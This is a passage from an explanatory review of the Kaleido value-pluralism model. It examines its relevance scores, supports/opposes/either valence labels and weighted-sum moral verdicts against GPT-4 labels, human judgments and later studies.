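List length could plausibly explain Kaleido's lead over GPT-4. The shorter, default and longer settings all use the same 3B model and differ only in their thresholds, yet the overall win rate rises from 39% with five entries to 55.5% with about eight and 58% with about eleven. GPT-4's lists have seven entries. Linear interpolation between the shorter and default settings gives a seven-entry list from Kaleido a win rate of about 49% overall, 51% for coverage and 49% for accuracy. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it suggests that the default version's whole lead could come from listing about one more entry than GPT-4. A tie would still be a good result for an open model with 3 billion parameters. The 770M and 11B versions did slightly better than the default 3B version with lists of the same length, so they may keep a small lead.

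List length doesn't fully explain the results, since the smallest version has longer lists than the default and wins only 32% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo also lists more entries than GPT-4 and loses. A longer list seems to help when the extra entries are decent, which is reasonable for coverage but harder to defend for accuracy. Accuracy was judged by fewer mistakes or a higher share of relevant entries, so a strict setting that keeps only the best candidates should do well, but the shorter lists won only 32% of the accuracy comparisons and the longer ones won 69%.

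Either the workers let length influence their answers about accuracy, or the entries that the strict setting removed were as good as those it kept. I think the first is probably the larger factor.

The two workers who judged the same pair of lists agreed on which was more accurate only 46% of the time, barely more than expected by chance (kappa 0.05). They agreed more on coverage (kappa 0.39), which workers can judge largely by counting entries.

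Sorensen and colleagues ran ablations, switching off one part of the system at a time. The results are easier to interpret when the lists are equally long. Without relevance scores, the system returned 11.2 entries and won 51.9% of the comparisons overall. The version with longer lists, which used the scores, returned almost the same number of entries and won 58.0%. Removing duplicates made a similar difference, raising the win rate from 50.0% to 55.5% for lists of 8.2 entries. Both differences are less than twice their standard error, so each could be chance, but coverage and accuracy moved in the same direction in both cases.

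The one-pass model was trained on the same data but writes the whole list at once, as GPT-4 did. It won 42.5% of the comparisons, averaging 6.8 entries per list. The same straight-line estimate gives the full system a win rate of about 48% at that length, so generating many candidates and filtering them seems to help beyond making the lists longer.

### What the relevance score predicts

The relevance score comes from training the model to tell whether GPT-4 listed an entry for a given action or the entry came from another situation. The default model gets this right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To test the score against people, Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 relevance judgments for each of about 700 entries and correlated the score with the share of people who called the entry relevant.

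| Model | Accuracy on listed and borrowed entries | Correlation with people's judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60M | 66.0% | 0.28 |
| 220M | 83.5% | 0.30 |
| 770M | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| 3B | 88.4% | 0.30 |
| 11B | 89.1% | 0.25 |

The correlations are weak, though positive and very unlikely to be due to chance. Even at 0.31, the score accounts for only about 10% of the variation in people's answers. The two columns are also largely unrelated. The smallest model is much worse than the others at recognising GPT-4's entries but predicts people's judgments about as well.

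One reason is that the training target is whether GPT-4 listed an entry, not whether people find it relevant. Every listed entry gets the same "yes" label, however far-fetched. For "Tipping to your landlord", GPT-4 listed a duty of gratitude. Only 8% of the people asked in a separate study personally agreed with that claim, though agreeing with a claim is a stricter test than finding it relevant. The relevance data treats that duty as just as relevant to tipping a landlord as safety is to speeding.

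The model also learns little about borderline cases from the borrowed entries, because it can reject most of those entries by checking whether they are roughly on topic.

The choice of entries for the human test lowers the correlation further. All 700 entries are ones that GPT-4 had listed for 100 test situations, so none are borrowed. The reported agreement between workers implies that about 94% of their answers were "relevant". The model therefore has to rank entries that workers nearly always accepted and that all had the same label in the data. A model that gave 1 to every listed entry and 0 to every borrowed one would have perfect accuracy in the first column, but its correlation in the second would be undefined because all 700 entries would have the same score. The correlation would almost certainly have been higher if the test had included obviously irrelevant entries.

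People's answers are noisy too. Fleiss' kappa for relevance was only 0.073. If we treat this as the reliability ρ of a single answer, the reliability of an average of k answers is

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 18 answers, R is about 0.59. The highest expected correlation, even for a perfect predictor, is the square root of R, or about 0.77. Noise therefore lowers the correlation somewhat, but a score that closely tracked people's views would still have had a correlation far above 0.31.

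The 11B model has the highest accuracy but the lowest correlation. Sorensen and colleagues note that its scores are much more confident and suggest that this overconfidence may fit people's judgments poorly. This is plausible because a model that better predicts GPT-4's lists would tend to score every listed entry near 1, which leaves less variation to correlate with people's answers. However, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.035, so the gap between 0.25 and 0.31 may be noise.

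The score is useful for removing off-topic entries but much less useful for ranking the rest. The scores for biking to work all lie between 0.98 and 1.00, partly because the filter had already removed the lower ones. Their closeness does not show that convenience and the environment matter about equally to the decision.

### Later work with human judgments

Sorensen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they would like to train models on human relevance ratings. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen's 2025 doctoral dissertation, reprints the Kaleido results and still leaves this to future work. It also lists as a limitation that ValuePrism's values are mostly phrases of a few words, which directly affects relevance. "Respect", for example, may be relevant to an action if it means respect for one's parents and irrelevant if it means respect for the law, but the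 model gives it a single score.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) describes ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ValuePrism and ValueBench to judge relevance and valence. ValueBench contains about 2,000 items from 44 psychological questionnaires, covering 453 values. Psychologists wrote these items to measure particular values, so the link between item and value doesn't depend on GPT-4. But questionnaire items are usually written to express a value clearly, unlike the situations in ValuePrism. The relevance labels for those situations still come from GPT-4.

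The closest work to training a model on human relevance ratings uses ratings of texts instead of actions. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) had 1,079 people rate from 0 to 6 how strongly posts on X express each of the 19 Schwartz values. For each post, it compared a model's ranking of the values with one person's ranking. GPT-4o reached an average correlation of 0.165 without training on the ratings, and 0.294 after fine-tuning on the average ratings of the 600 posts that people agreed on most. The rankings of two people who rated the same post correlated at only 0.201.

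These numbers aren't comparable with Kaleido's, because one person's ratings are much noisier than the share of 18 answers, and a post can express a value that has little to do with any decision. But the improvement is encouraging, since it took a fairly small number of labelled posts. Participants earned $15 an hour and took about an hour each, so the ratings cost around $16,000 in pay, about fifteen times as much as GPT-4's labels for ValuePrism.

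Less human data is available on which values are relevant to a decision. When two annotators checked 20 workplace scenarios in *VIAS*, they disagreed about competence, leadership, reliability, transparency and proactivity. Most of these values are so general that one could connect them to almost any decision at work, which makes it hard to say when they are irrelevant.

Other researchers have people write the list of considerations. *MoReBench* (2025) contains more than 23,000 human-written criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios, about 23 per scenario. Some criteria cover the considerations a good answer should identify, and others cover its logic or whether its advice is harmful. A model scored against such a list can't gain by imitating GPT-4, but it can lose points for omitting something that only the list's writer thought of.

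*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) has a model and a human philosopher each write criteria for analysing the same dilemma, then compares the two lists in both directions. A second language model checks whether each of the philosopher's moral points appears in the first model's list. The researchers then remove the points that both lists share and examine whether the first model's remaining points are relevant considerations that the philosopher missed. The same design would suit Kaleido, whose additions to GPT-4's lists counted as errors when its thresholds were set. However, the design relies on a language model to decide when two differently worded points are the same.

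Some systems already act on relevance judgments. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use them to tailor advice to a person's values. A prompted language model gives each of the 19 Schwartz values a relevance r of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the user's question. A questionnaire supplies the user's priority u for each value, measured relative to that user's own average. The system multiplies the two,

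s = u × r

and bases its advice on the two values with the highest s. This adds the importance of a value to the person, which J leaves out.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave town for a better job although their parents need help. Achievement has a priority of 0.5 and a relevance of 1, stimulation has 0.8 and 0.5, and caring has 0.3 and 1. The products are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the advice will focus on the two highest, achievement and stimulation. If the model had made the borderline judgment about stimulation differently and scored it as irrelevant, caring would have taken its place and the advice would have taken the parents into account.

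Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that responses matched users' values better when they gave the model only the values selected this way instead of the whole profile, which is indirect evidence that the relevance labels are useful. They rely on earlier studies for evidence that the labels are accurate. In those studies, models labeled the values in texts and agreed with the human consensus more often than individual annotators did. A model that does this well could still misjudge which values matter to a question that mentions none of them.

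## Deciding whether a value supports or opposes the action

Once Kaleido has a short list of relevant entries, it gives each one a valence: "supports", "opposes" or "either".

### From probabilities to a label

A language model gives a score z to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities. If we consider only the three labels, the probability of label d is

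P(d) = exp(z_d) / (exp(z_supports) + exp(z_opposes) + exp(z_either))

The three probabilities add up to 1, and the system returns the label with the highest one. Sorensen and colleagues show the numbers for "Biking to work instead of driving" on their code page. Here are four of the eight entries:

| Entry | Supports | Opposes | Either | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health and fitness | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Supports |
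| Right to choose one's mode of transportation | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 | Either |
| Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 | Either |
| Convenience | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 | Opposes |

The model gives "supports" a probability of 1.00 for the other four entries, all about health or the environment. The probabilities add useful information to the label. For example, the model labels convenience "opposes" but gives "either" a probability of 0.22, which is reasonable because biking can be quicker in a congested city.

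These probabilities don't measure how strongly an action supports a value. Training rewards the model for putting a high probability on the label that GPT-4 chose. If GPT-4 had labelled 100 very similar cases and chosen "opposes" 75 times, "either" 22 times and "supports" 3 times, the best possible prediction would match those proportions, as in the row for convenience. For "Do a pushup" and the value of health, Kaleido gives "supports" a probability of 0.9996 because the direction is obvious, even though a single push-up does almost nothing for health.

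Some applications need a single number. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* subtracts the probability of "opposes" from the probability of "supports", which would give convenience a score of −0.72. If the value is irrelevant or the label is "either", it treats the value as unmeasured. Without the rule for "either", the duty to obey traffic laws would score 0.12 and look like weak support, even though the model's main prediction is that the answer depends on the circumstances.

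### What "either" can mean

GPT-4's instructions allowed it to answer "either" for anything that could support or oppose the action. In the examples that Sorensen and colleagues print from ValuePrism, GPT-4 gave that answer for quite different reasons.

Often the description leaves out a fact needed to decide whether a value supports or opposes the action. For "Giving your friend a dog for his birthday", GPT-4 gave the duty to consider animal welfare the label "either", because the description doesn't mention whether the dog will have a safe home and proper care. One more sentence could be enough to decide. Similarly, Kaleido's label for consent in "Leticia kisses Marco" becomes "opposes" when the description adds that Marco doesn't agree.

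A value can also both support and oppose an action when the facts are clear. Declaring all of one's income to the tax authorities costs money now but avoids fines later, so GPT-4 gave financial security the label "either". Knowing the exact sums might help someone decide which effect is larger, but both effects would remain.

The right to choose one's mode of transportation protects driving as much as biking, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. "Either" is an odd label for this, since the right never opposes biking. GPT-4 also used the label for weak support. For example, it labeled inclusivity "either" for giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, on the grounds that the speaker may not benefit the students directly.

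None of this is the same as uncertainty in the model. Suppose Kaleido gives one entry the probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 for "supports", "opposes" and "either", and another entry 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05. For the first, the model strongly predicts that the answer depends on something. For the second, it predicts that the value has a definite direction but barely favours one direction over the other. The second entry gets the label "supports", and someone who sees only the label has no warning that it was nearly a coin toss. (The distinction isn't perfectly clean. GPT-4 may sometimes have chosen "either" as a hedge, and Kaleido would have learned to predict those hedges too.)

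The best way to handle an "either" rating depends on the reason for it. If a fact is missing, a system can ask the user whether the friend has room for a dog. If the value both supports and opposes the action, the user has to weigh the effects. If the model's probabilities are evenly split, it would be better to get a second opinion. Kaleido's label doesn't distinguish these cases, although its explanations sometimes do.

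GPT-4 was also inconsistent about when a missing fact calls for "either". In the example of the friend's coupon, it labelled honesty "either" because the friend might not have agreed. But it labelled the duty to respect others' property "opposes", even though its explanation described this as a duty not to use the coupon without permission. A student model can't learn a consistent rule from such labels because they don't follow one.

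### Why people accept labels that differ from GPT-4's

The default version of Kaleido, with 3 billion parameters, chooses the same valence as GPT-4 for 80.8% of the entries in ValuePrism's test data. When Sorensen and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether the models' labels were correct, the workers accepted 92.0% of Kaleido's and 93.1% of GPT-4's. Three workers judged each of 698 entries from 100 test situations.

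| Model | Same label as GPT-4 | Accepted by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60M | 59.7% | 72.3% |
| 220M | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| 770M | 79.2% | 90.3% |
| 3B (default) | 80.8% | 92.0% |
| 11B | 81.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | – | 93.1% |

The first column counts identical labels, so only one answer per entry can count as right. The second counts how often people accept a label they have already seen, and they may find more than one label acceptable.

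For example, GPT-4 gave the label "either" to the value of personal benefit when the action was keeping $20 found on the street and using it to pay for an infant's healthcare bills. Its explanation, however, mentions only that the money could benefit the finder. If Kaleido answered "supports", it would lose a point in the first column, even though most people would probably accept the answer.

People must often accept Kaleido's label even when it differs from GPT-4's. The two models' labels differ for 19.2% of entries. Suppose this rate also holds for the 698 entries that people judged, where they accepted 92.0% of Kaleido's labels. If people accepted every label on which the models agreed, that would account for 80.8 of the 92.0 percentage points. The other 11.2 points would have to come from entries where the models differ, so people must have accepted at least 58% of Kaleido's labels there.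 More realistically, if people accepted the shared labels at GPT-4's overall rate of 93.1%, they accepted about 87% of Kaleido's labels where the models differ.

So the workers probably wouldn't consider most of the disagreements with GPT-4 mistakes. Many are likely to be between "either" and one of the other two labels, where both answers can be defended, rather than between "supports" and "opposes". The small gain from 3 to 11 billion parameters fits this too. If GPT-4's choice between "either" and "opposes" is partly arbitrary, even a much larger student model can't predict it reliably.

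The workers saw each label before judging it, but they still rejected over a quarter of the smallest model's labels. They agreed with each other more on valence (Fleiss' kappa 0.345) than on relevance (0.073), partly because the weaker models gave them more obvious errors to reject.

The two columns rise together, with a gap of 11 to 13 points at every size. This is more reassuring than the results for relevance, where how well a model recognised GPT-4's entries was only weakly related to people's judgments. The 3B model, the 11B model and GPT-4 are too close to rank, because each acceptance rate has a standard error of nearly one percentage point.

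### When the label and the explanation disagree

Sorensen and colleagues print the default model's full output for ten randomly chosen test situations. In at least three of them, an explanation points in the opposite direction from its label:

| Action | Entry | Explanation, shortened | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling with my boss | Loyalty | Gambling may show loyalty if it is occasional or harmless | Opposes |
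| Honking ten times at a driver who cuts me off | Respect for others | Honking may show concern for the well-being of others | Opposes |
| Rising against an evil government | Right to life, liberty and security | The government's actions may threaten this right | Opposes |

When a label and its explanation don't match, either one could be wrong. For gambling, the explanation is reasonable, but "either" would have been a better label. For honking, the label is fine, but the explanation is strange because few people honk ten times out of concern for others. For the uprising, one could defend the label by arguing that uprisings get people killed, but the explanation gives a reason to rise up.

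The output for "Driving at the maximum speed of the road" contains a different kind of error. Kaleido labels rule-following and the duty to follow traffic laws "opposes", and its explanation for the duty mentions that drivers must obey speed limits. That is true, but it doesn't show that this driver is breaking one. The correct label depends on whether the driver is speeding, and a reader could easily accept the label and explanation without noticing that Kaleido has assumed so.

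A model's label and explanation can agree and both be wrong. For "Showing my blind child a picture", Kaleido labelled education "supports", and its explanation was that the child would learn to recognise and appreciate visual content. GPT-4 did better on a similar case, giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf. It labelled empathy "opposes", because someone who understood the students' needs might choose another gift.

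The mismatches are possible because Kaleido produces the label and the explanation separately. Training on explanations doesn't improve the labels. When Sorensen and colleagues left that task out of the training data, the model still matched 80.8% of GPT-4's valence labels.

GPT-4 worked differently when it wrote ValuePrism. It wrote the explanation first and put the valence in brackets after it, so the label could follow from the reason it had just given. If e is the explanation, d the valence, s the situation and v the value, GPT-4 drew from

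P(e, d | s, v) = P(e | s, v) × P(d | s, v, e)

Given a situation s and a value v, Kaleido learns the probability of a reason, P(e | s, v), separately from the probability of a label, P(d | s, v). The label's probability is no longer conditioned on the reason, so the connection between the two is lost.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the error about loyalty. Suppose GPT-4 would label loyalty "opposes" 60% of the time, giving one of three reasons, each 20% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it would label loyalty "supports", always because gambling together shows loyalty to the boss. The label and reason agree in every answer. A student that learned these frequencies perfectly would still contradict itself, because it would choose "opposes" as the most probable label, at 60%, and showing loyalty to the boss as the most probable reason, at 40%.

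One fix would be to include the explanation in the input used to predict the valence. The explanation and the label would then agree more often, but a bad explanation could turn a good label into a bad one, as might happen with the honking. Writing one after the other also doesn't guarantee that they agree, as GPT-4's labels for the $20 and the coupon show.

Users can still check Kaleido's label against its explanation. If the explanation contradicts the label, someone should review the entry.

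### A test for invented considerations

A system that looks for values on both sides may invent them where there are none. Sorensen and colleagues compare this to false balance in journalism, where a report treats a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. To test for it, they wrote ten bad actions that no reasonable value they could think of would support, and ten good ones that none would oppose. The bad actions include genocide, neglecting your child and lying to someone just to hurt them. The good ones include making a friend smile and treating others with respect.

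Sorensen and colleagues tested the system on the 20 situations after they had finished developing it. The system produced no supporting entries for the bad actions and no opposing entries for the good ones. They call this limited evidence, which is fair.

If the system invents a consideration in a share p of such situations, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent cases is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%, so the result is compatible with a failure in one situation out of seven. For the ten bad actions alone, the limit is about 26%. Both limits assume that the situations are a random sample of extreme cases, but the researchers chose them by hand.

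The wording also makes the test easier, because several descriptions rule out the opposing consideration, which real descriptions rarely do. Examples are "Killing someone without cause", "Breaking a promise without a good reason" and "Give to those in need if you can afford to". Without "if you can afford to", financial security would be a sensible objection to giving.

Far-fetched considerations seem more likely in cases that are odd or somewhat one-sided. ValuePrism contains some far-fetched considerations. For "Killing a potato to save a frog", GPT-4 listed respect for nature, on the grounds that interfering with which being lives or dies could upset the natural balance. Only 24% of the people surveyed agreed. The same share agreed that Somali pirates who ransom a ship to feed their families are pursuing justice by reducing economic inequality. Kaleido learned from entries like these,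 but the 20 situations don't test whether it generates similar ones.

The test also counts only entries with a definite direction, so an invented consideration labeled "either" would pass. A system that listed only values on the more popular side would get a perfect score. A better test would mix extreme cases with real dilemmas and check that the system both leaves out invented considerations and keeps genuine ones.

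### Graded scales and newer models

Three labels can't distinguish mild from severe opposition to a value, but a scale can. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas between two Schwartz values, such as a plan for total data surveillance that sets security against self-direction. GPT-4o then rated each response on both values, from −2 (critical of the value) to +2 (defending it). These ratings measure what a response expresses about a value, which is slightly different from whether an action supports it.

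To check the ratings, Zhang and colleagues had three undergraduates rate 150 of the responses. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the students' at 0.735 on average, compared with 0.763 between the students. Each response involved two of the ten values, so each correlation uses only about 30 responses, and the gap could easily be noise. GPT-4o's ratings had a similar correlation, 0.774, with those of another model, Qwen3.6-plus.

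A correlation is a weak test of direction, however, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves it unchanged. If people rate three responses −1, 0 and +1 and a model rates them 0, +1 and +2, the correlation is 1, but the model rates a critical response as neutral and a neutral one as supportive. Zhang and colleagues treat 0 as neutral, so reporting how often the model's ratings had the same sign as people's would also have been useful.

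A graded scale also has no obvious place for mixed valence. A response that strongly defends security on one point and strongly criticises it on another might get a 0, the same as a response that takes no position. Other schemes code direction but not strength. ValueEval'24 labels whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, while Rakshit and colleagues first detect which values are present and then assign each a stance. Detecting values first avoids forcing a direction onto an absent value, but a value missed at that step never gets a stance.

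Some later tests measure valence more directly. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* compared three models on 200 questionnaire items covering 50 values kept out of the training data. Kaleido got the valence right for 82.5% of the items, GPT-4 Turbo for 87.5%, and the paper's own model, ValueLlama, for 91.5%, which is eight more items than GPT-4 Turbo. Of the 200 items, 146 support their value and 54 oppose it, so a model that always answered "supports" would score 73%. None of the items has "either" as its correct answer, so Kaleido loses points whenever it gives that answer. ValueLlama had an advantage because it was trained on other items from the same collection of questionnaires.

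Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) tested newer models in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*. They needed to link questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, to six moral foundations (broad concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority). Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose one foundation or none for each question, and marked whether the answer scale endorses or opposes it. Three of the researchers also labelled 40 of the questions. In 92% to 96% of the cases where a person and the models chose the same foundation, they also agreed on whether the scale endorses or opposes it.

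That rate is high, but it leaves out every question where they disagreed about the foundation, and those are probably harder. With at most 40 questions, each disagreement changes the rate by at least 2.5 points. As in the questionnaire test, "it depends" is not an option. Survey questions are written to be clear, so a model could do very well on them and still struggle with the coupon or gambling boss cases.

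Howard and colleagues also checked whether the combined labels gave sensible results. They used the labelled questions to score 15 countries on each foundation and compared the scores with those from a questionnaire designed to measure moral foundations. For loyalty, authority and sanctity (the idea that some things are sacred), the two rankings of countries agreed closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.84. For the other foundations, the correlations were weak or even negative, and the researchers dropped them. Most of those questions may still have been labelled with the right direction, since a question can be labelled correctly and still measure something other than the foundation.

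## Whether the ratings predict people's overall moral judgments

Kaleido rates values one at a time. Sorensen and colleagues built it to show the considerations on each side of a decision rather than to judge the action overall, but they also tried a simple way of turning its ratings into a verdict on whether the action is acceptable. Comparing these verdicts with people's is another way to check the ratings, and it is practical because large datasets of people's verdicts already exist, while human ratings of single values are scarce.

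### A weighted sum

The verdict on an action a is a sum over the values, rights and duties v that the system lists for it:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

R(v|a) is the relevance score and V(v|a) is the valence. For datasets with only two possible verdicts, Sorensen and colleagues set the "either" part of the valence to zero, so the valence in the formula must be three probabilities. The sum then gives separate totals for "supports", "opposes" and "either", and the natural verdict is the one with the largest total.

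Here is an example for lying to protect a friend's feelings, with invented numbers:

| Entry | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Trust | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.80 | 1.38 | 0.52 |

Honesty adds 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90 to "opposes" and trust adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the verdict is against the lie. A user who doesn't want honesty to count can set its weight to zero, which changes the totals to 0.80, 0.48 and 0.42 and the verdict to "supports". Sorensen and colleagues consider this the method's main attraction, since anyone can check how much each value contributed and remove the ones they reject.

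### What adding up the ratings assumes

The formula has no term for how much a value matters, so it uses relevance as a substitute for importance. Relevance is a poor substitute because the scores correlate only weakly with people's own judgments of relevance, and nearly every entry that survives the filter scores close to 1. For the eight entries that Sorensen and colleagues print for biking to work, the formula gives "supports" about 68% of the combined total, and the share is still about 68% when every relevance score is set to exactly 1. In practice the formula counts entries almost equally, so convenience matters about as much as health. A duty also counts about as much as any other entry, even though the paper defines duties as reasons that can be hard to override.

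Because each entry gets one vote, near-duplicates can change the result. Suppose the list for the lie also included a duty to care for one's friends, with the same ratings as the friend's well-being. The total for "supports" would rise from 0.80 to 1.52 and overtake "opposes", without any new consideration. This can easily happen because Kaleido doesn't check duties against values for duplicates. For "Stealing candy from a baby", it lists respect for others' property, the baby's right to have its property respected, and the duty to respect others' property. The repetition doesn't affect the result there because all seven entries oppose the theft, but it could in a closer case.

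The sum also rules out interactions between values, so one value can't cancel another. If Leticia kisses Marco without his consent, for example, many people would say that her affection doesn't count at all. Kaleido can partly allow for this because it reads the whole description when it rates affection.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compare this kind of sum with the Nash product, which multiplies the scores. If two values each favour an action by 80 to 20 and a third opposes it by 98 to 2, the sum favours the action by 162 to 138. The product favours opposing it by 39,200 to 12,800, because one very low score makes the product small. The paper reports that the two rules give different answers in 15% of cases built from Kaleido's data, but the counts beside that figure, 1,521 out of 98,694, come to 1.5%.

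Moore and colleagues also asked people in the United States to choose between health proposals that would benefit three groups to different degrees. When the product rule and the sum rule gave different results, participants' answers matched the product rule 54% to 76% of the time, depending on which charts they saw, and the sum rule 11% to 18% of the time. This is only indirect evidence against the sum rule, because dividing benefits between groups differs from weighing values in a single decision.

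Adding up ratings can also predict overall judgments well and still be the wrong rule. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten recent language models which of two people was morally better, first with one act per person and then with two. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The summed ratings of the single acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people with two acts. Yet every model rated people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong higher than people with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average, although the summed ratings of the two groups were nearly equal. Human judgments aren't purely additive either. The paper cites a 1974 experiment by Riskey and Birnbaum in which a person's worst deed largely determined the overall judgment and good deeds only partly made up for it. Both studies combine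 several acts by one person rather than several values bearing on one act, but values could well combine in a non-additive way too.

### Tests against people's verdicts

Sorensen and colleagues tested the formula on four parts of Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection of crowdsourced moral judgments used to train Delphi. Kaleido was not trained on these judgments. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the share of the most common judgment as a baseline.

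| | Social Bias Frames (online posts) | ETHICS (short scenarios) | Moral Stories | Social Chemistry (everyday norms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaleido's weighted sum | 64.4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
| After recalibration | 69.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 63.0 |
| Always the most common verdict | 63.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Delphi | 82.9 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 78.0 |

The sum beats the baseline by about 25 points on ETHICS and Moral Stories, which have two possible verdicts, but by less than 2 on the other two datasets, which also have a neutral verdict. One likely reason is that the "either" total has to serve as the neutral verdict, although an action may be neutral because little is at stake.

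The researchers did the recalibration with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learned from the human labels how to convert Kaleido's output into verdicts. This raised accuracy by 14.8 points on Social Chemistry and 4.9 on Social Bias Frames, but hardly changed it on the other two. The ratings must therefore have contained information that the plain sum didn't use.

Kaleido's output on Social Bias Frames suggests how this can happen. The values it most often lists in support of a post include freedom of speech and humour. Freedom of speech supports posting almost anything, hateful or not, so it raises the "supports" total for all posts but does little to predict which ones people accept. Recalibration can correct for this kind of shift.

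Delphi is still 8 to 15 points ahead after recalibration, which is unsurprising because it was trained on this kind of data. Newer models can also predict verdicts without listing values. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), four open models labeled 2,024 yes-or-no items from Norm Bank by searching for the most coherent set of answers overall. Every model reached at least 81% without human labels. These items have only two answers, so the figure isn't comparable with Kaleido's on the three-verdict parts, but it suggests that the case for using the weighted sum now depends on its transparency rather than its accuracy.

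### One value at a time on ETHICS

Sorensen and colleagues ran a separate test on the full ETHICS benchmark, which covers five areas of morality. For each area, they wrote a template for querying Kaleido about a single value, duty or trait, instead of using the sum. For justice, Kaleido judges whether fairness supports or opposes a statement, such as a house cleaner's claim to deserve a new car from the boss for cleaning every day. For virtue, it judges whether a character trait is relevant to the scenario. They gave ChatGPT a few solved examples first but gave Kaleido none.

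| Area | Kaleido | ChatGPT | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice | 17.5 | 17.6 | 6.3 |
| Deontology (duties and excuses) | 19.8 | 20.6 | 6.3 |
| Virtue | 33.1 | 24.9 | 8.2 |
| Utilitarianism (which outcome is more pleasant) | 76.5 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| Commonsense | 71.5 | 80.3 | 50.0 |

The scores for justice and deontology look very low because a model gets credit only if it answers all four related examples correctly, which random guessing would do one time in sixteen. If errors were independent, a score of 17.5% would correspond to about 65% accuracy on single examples, which is better than chance but not impressive. Alizadeh and colleagues, who scored single examples, report about 80% on justice and deontology for the smallest Llama model they tested and 94% for the largest. Kaleido's average falls from 43.7% to 36.4% on the benchmark's harder test set.

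The researchers tried up to ten templates per area and kept the one that did best on 1,000 labelled training examples. The method is therefore not strictly zero-shot, because human labels influenced the wording of the question, though not the model.

This is a more direct test of the valence ratings than Norm Bank, since there are no ratings of other values to offset a mistake. Its weakness is that the reference labels record whether people judged a claim reasonable, which is slightly different from whether fairness supports it.

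### When the totals are spread out

A close result may be informative in itself. If the values point in different directions, the verdict depends on which of them a person puts first, so people should disagree more. Sorensen and colleagues measured how spread out the combined output is by its entropy. If p is the share of the total that goes to each of the three outcomes, then

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

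If every entry firmly opposes an action, the entropy H is close to 0. The invented totals for the lie give shares of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.19, so H is 1.47, near the maximum of 1.58.

The researchers tested this on two datasets. MoralChoice contains 687 scenarios designed to have a clear answer and 680 designed to be ambiguous. In Social Chemistry, crowdworkers estimated how many people would agree with a judgment about an action. The researchers treated estimates of at least 99% as uncontroversial and estimates below 50% as controversial. In both datasets, situations with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although Kaleido had not been trained to predict either.

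This is encouraging because Kaleido seems to detect real conflicts between values, not just the more popular side. But the test leaves out the harder cases in between. The Social Chemistry labels are also guesses about how much people disagree, and the cut-off is odd because an action is hardly controversial if only 5% of people would agree that it is bad.

High entropy is also ambiguous, because it can come from values that conflict or from Kaleido's uncertainty about which way each value points. If one value firmly supports an action and another firmly opposes it, the totals are the same as when Kaleido rates both values 50% "supports" and 50% "opposes".

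### Correct verdicts from wrong ratings

Accuracy well above the baseline is evidence that the ratings carry moral information, since random labels wouldn't produce it. It is much weaker evidence that each rating is correct, because errors can cancel out. In the example of the lie, if the valences of honesty and the friend's well-being were swapped, honesty would support lying and the friend's well-being would oppose it. Both ratings would be clearly wrong, but the totals would be 0.88 for "supports" and 1.29 for "opposes", which gives the same verdict as before.

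A model could also often predict the overall moral judgment correctly without judging each value separately, by labelling every value "opposes" whenever it classified an action as bad. Kaleido's list for the stolen candy looks a little like this, because it labels happiness "opposes" even though its explanation mentions that the thief may feel happy for a while.

A wrong verdict does not show that the ratings are wrong, either. On Social Chemistry, the accuracy of the verdicts rose by almost 15 points while the ratings stayed the same. People may also agree about one consideration and disagree about the verdict. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people annotated 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly about what would be best for the person described (Fleiss' kappa 0.92), but much less about the right decision (0.32 and 0.36 in two versions of the question). A system could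 always identify what would be best for the person and still often fail to predict an individual's verdict.

It is therefore better to test the steps separately. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) gives general-purpose models separate scores for identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them and reaching a conclusion.

### Later tests of value-based prediction

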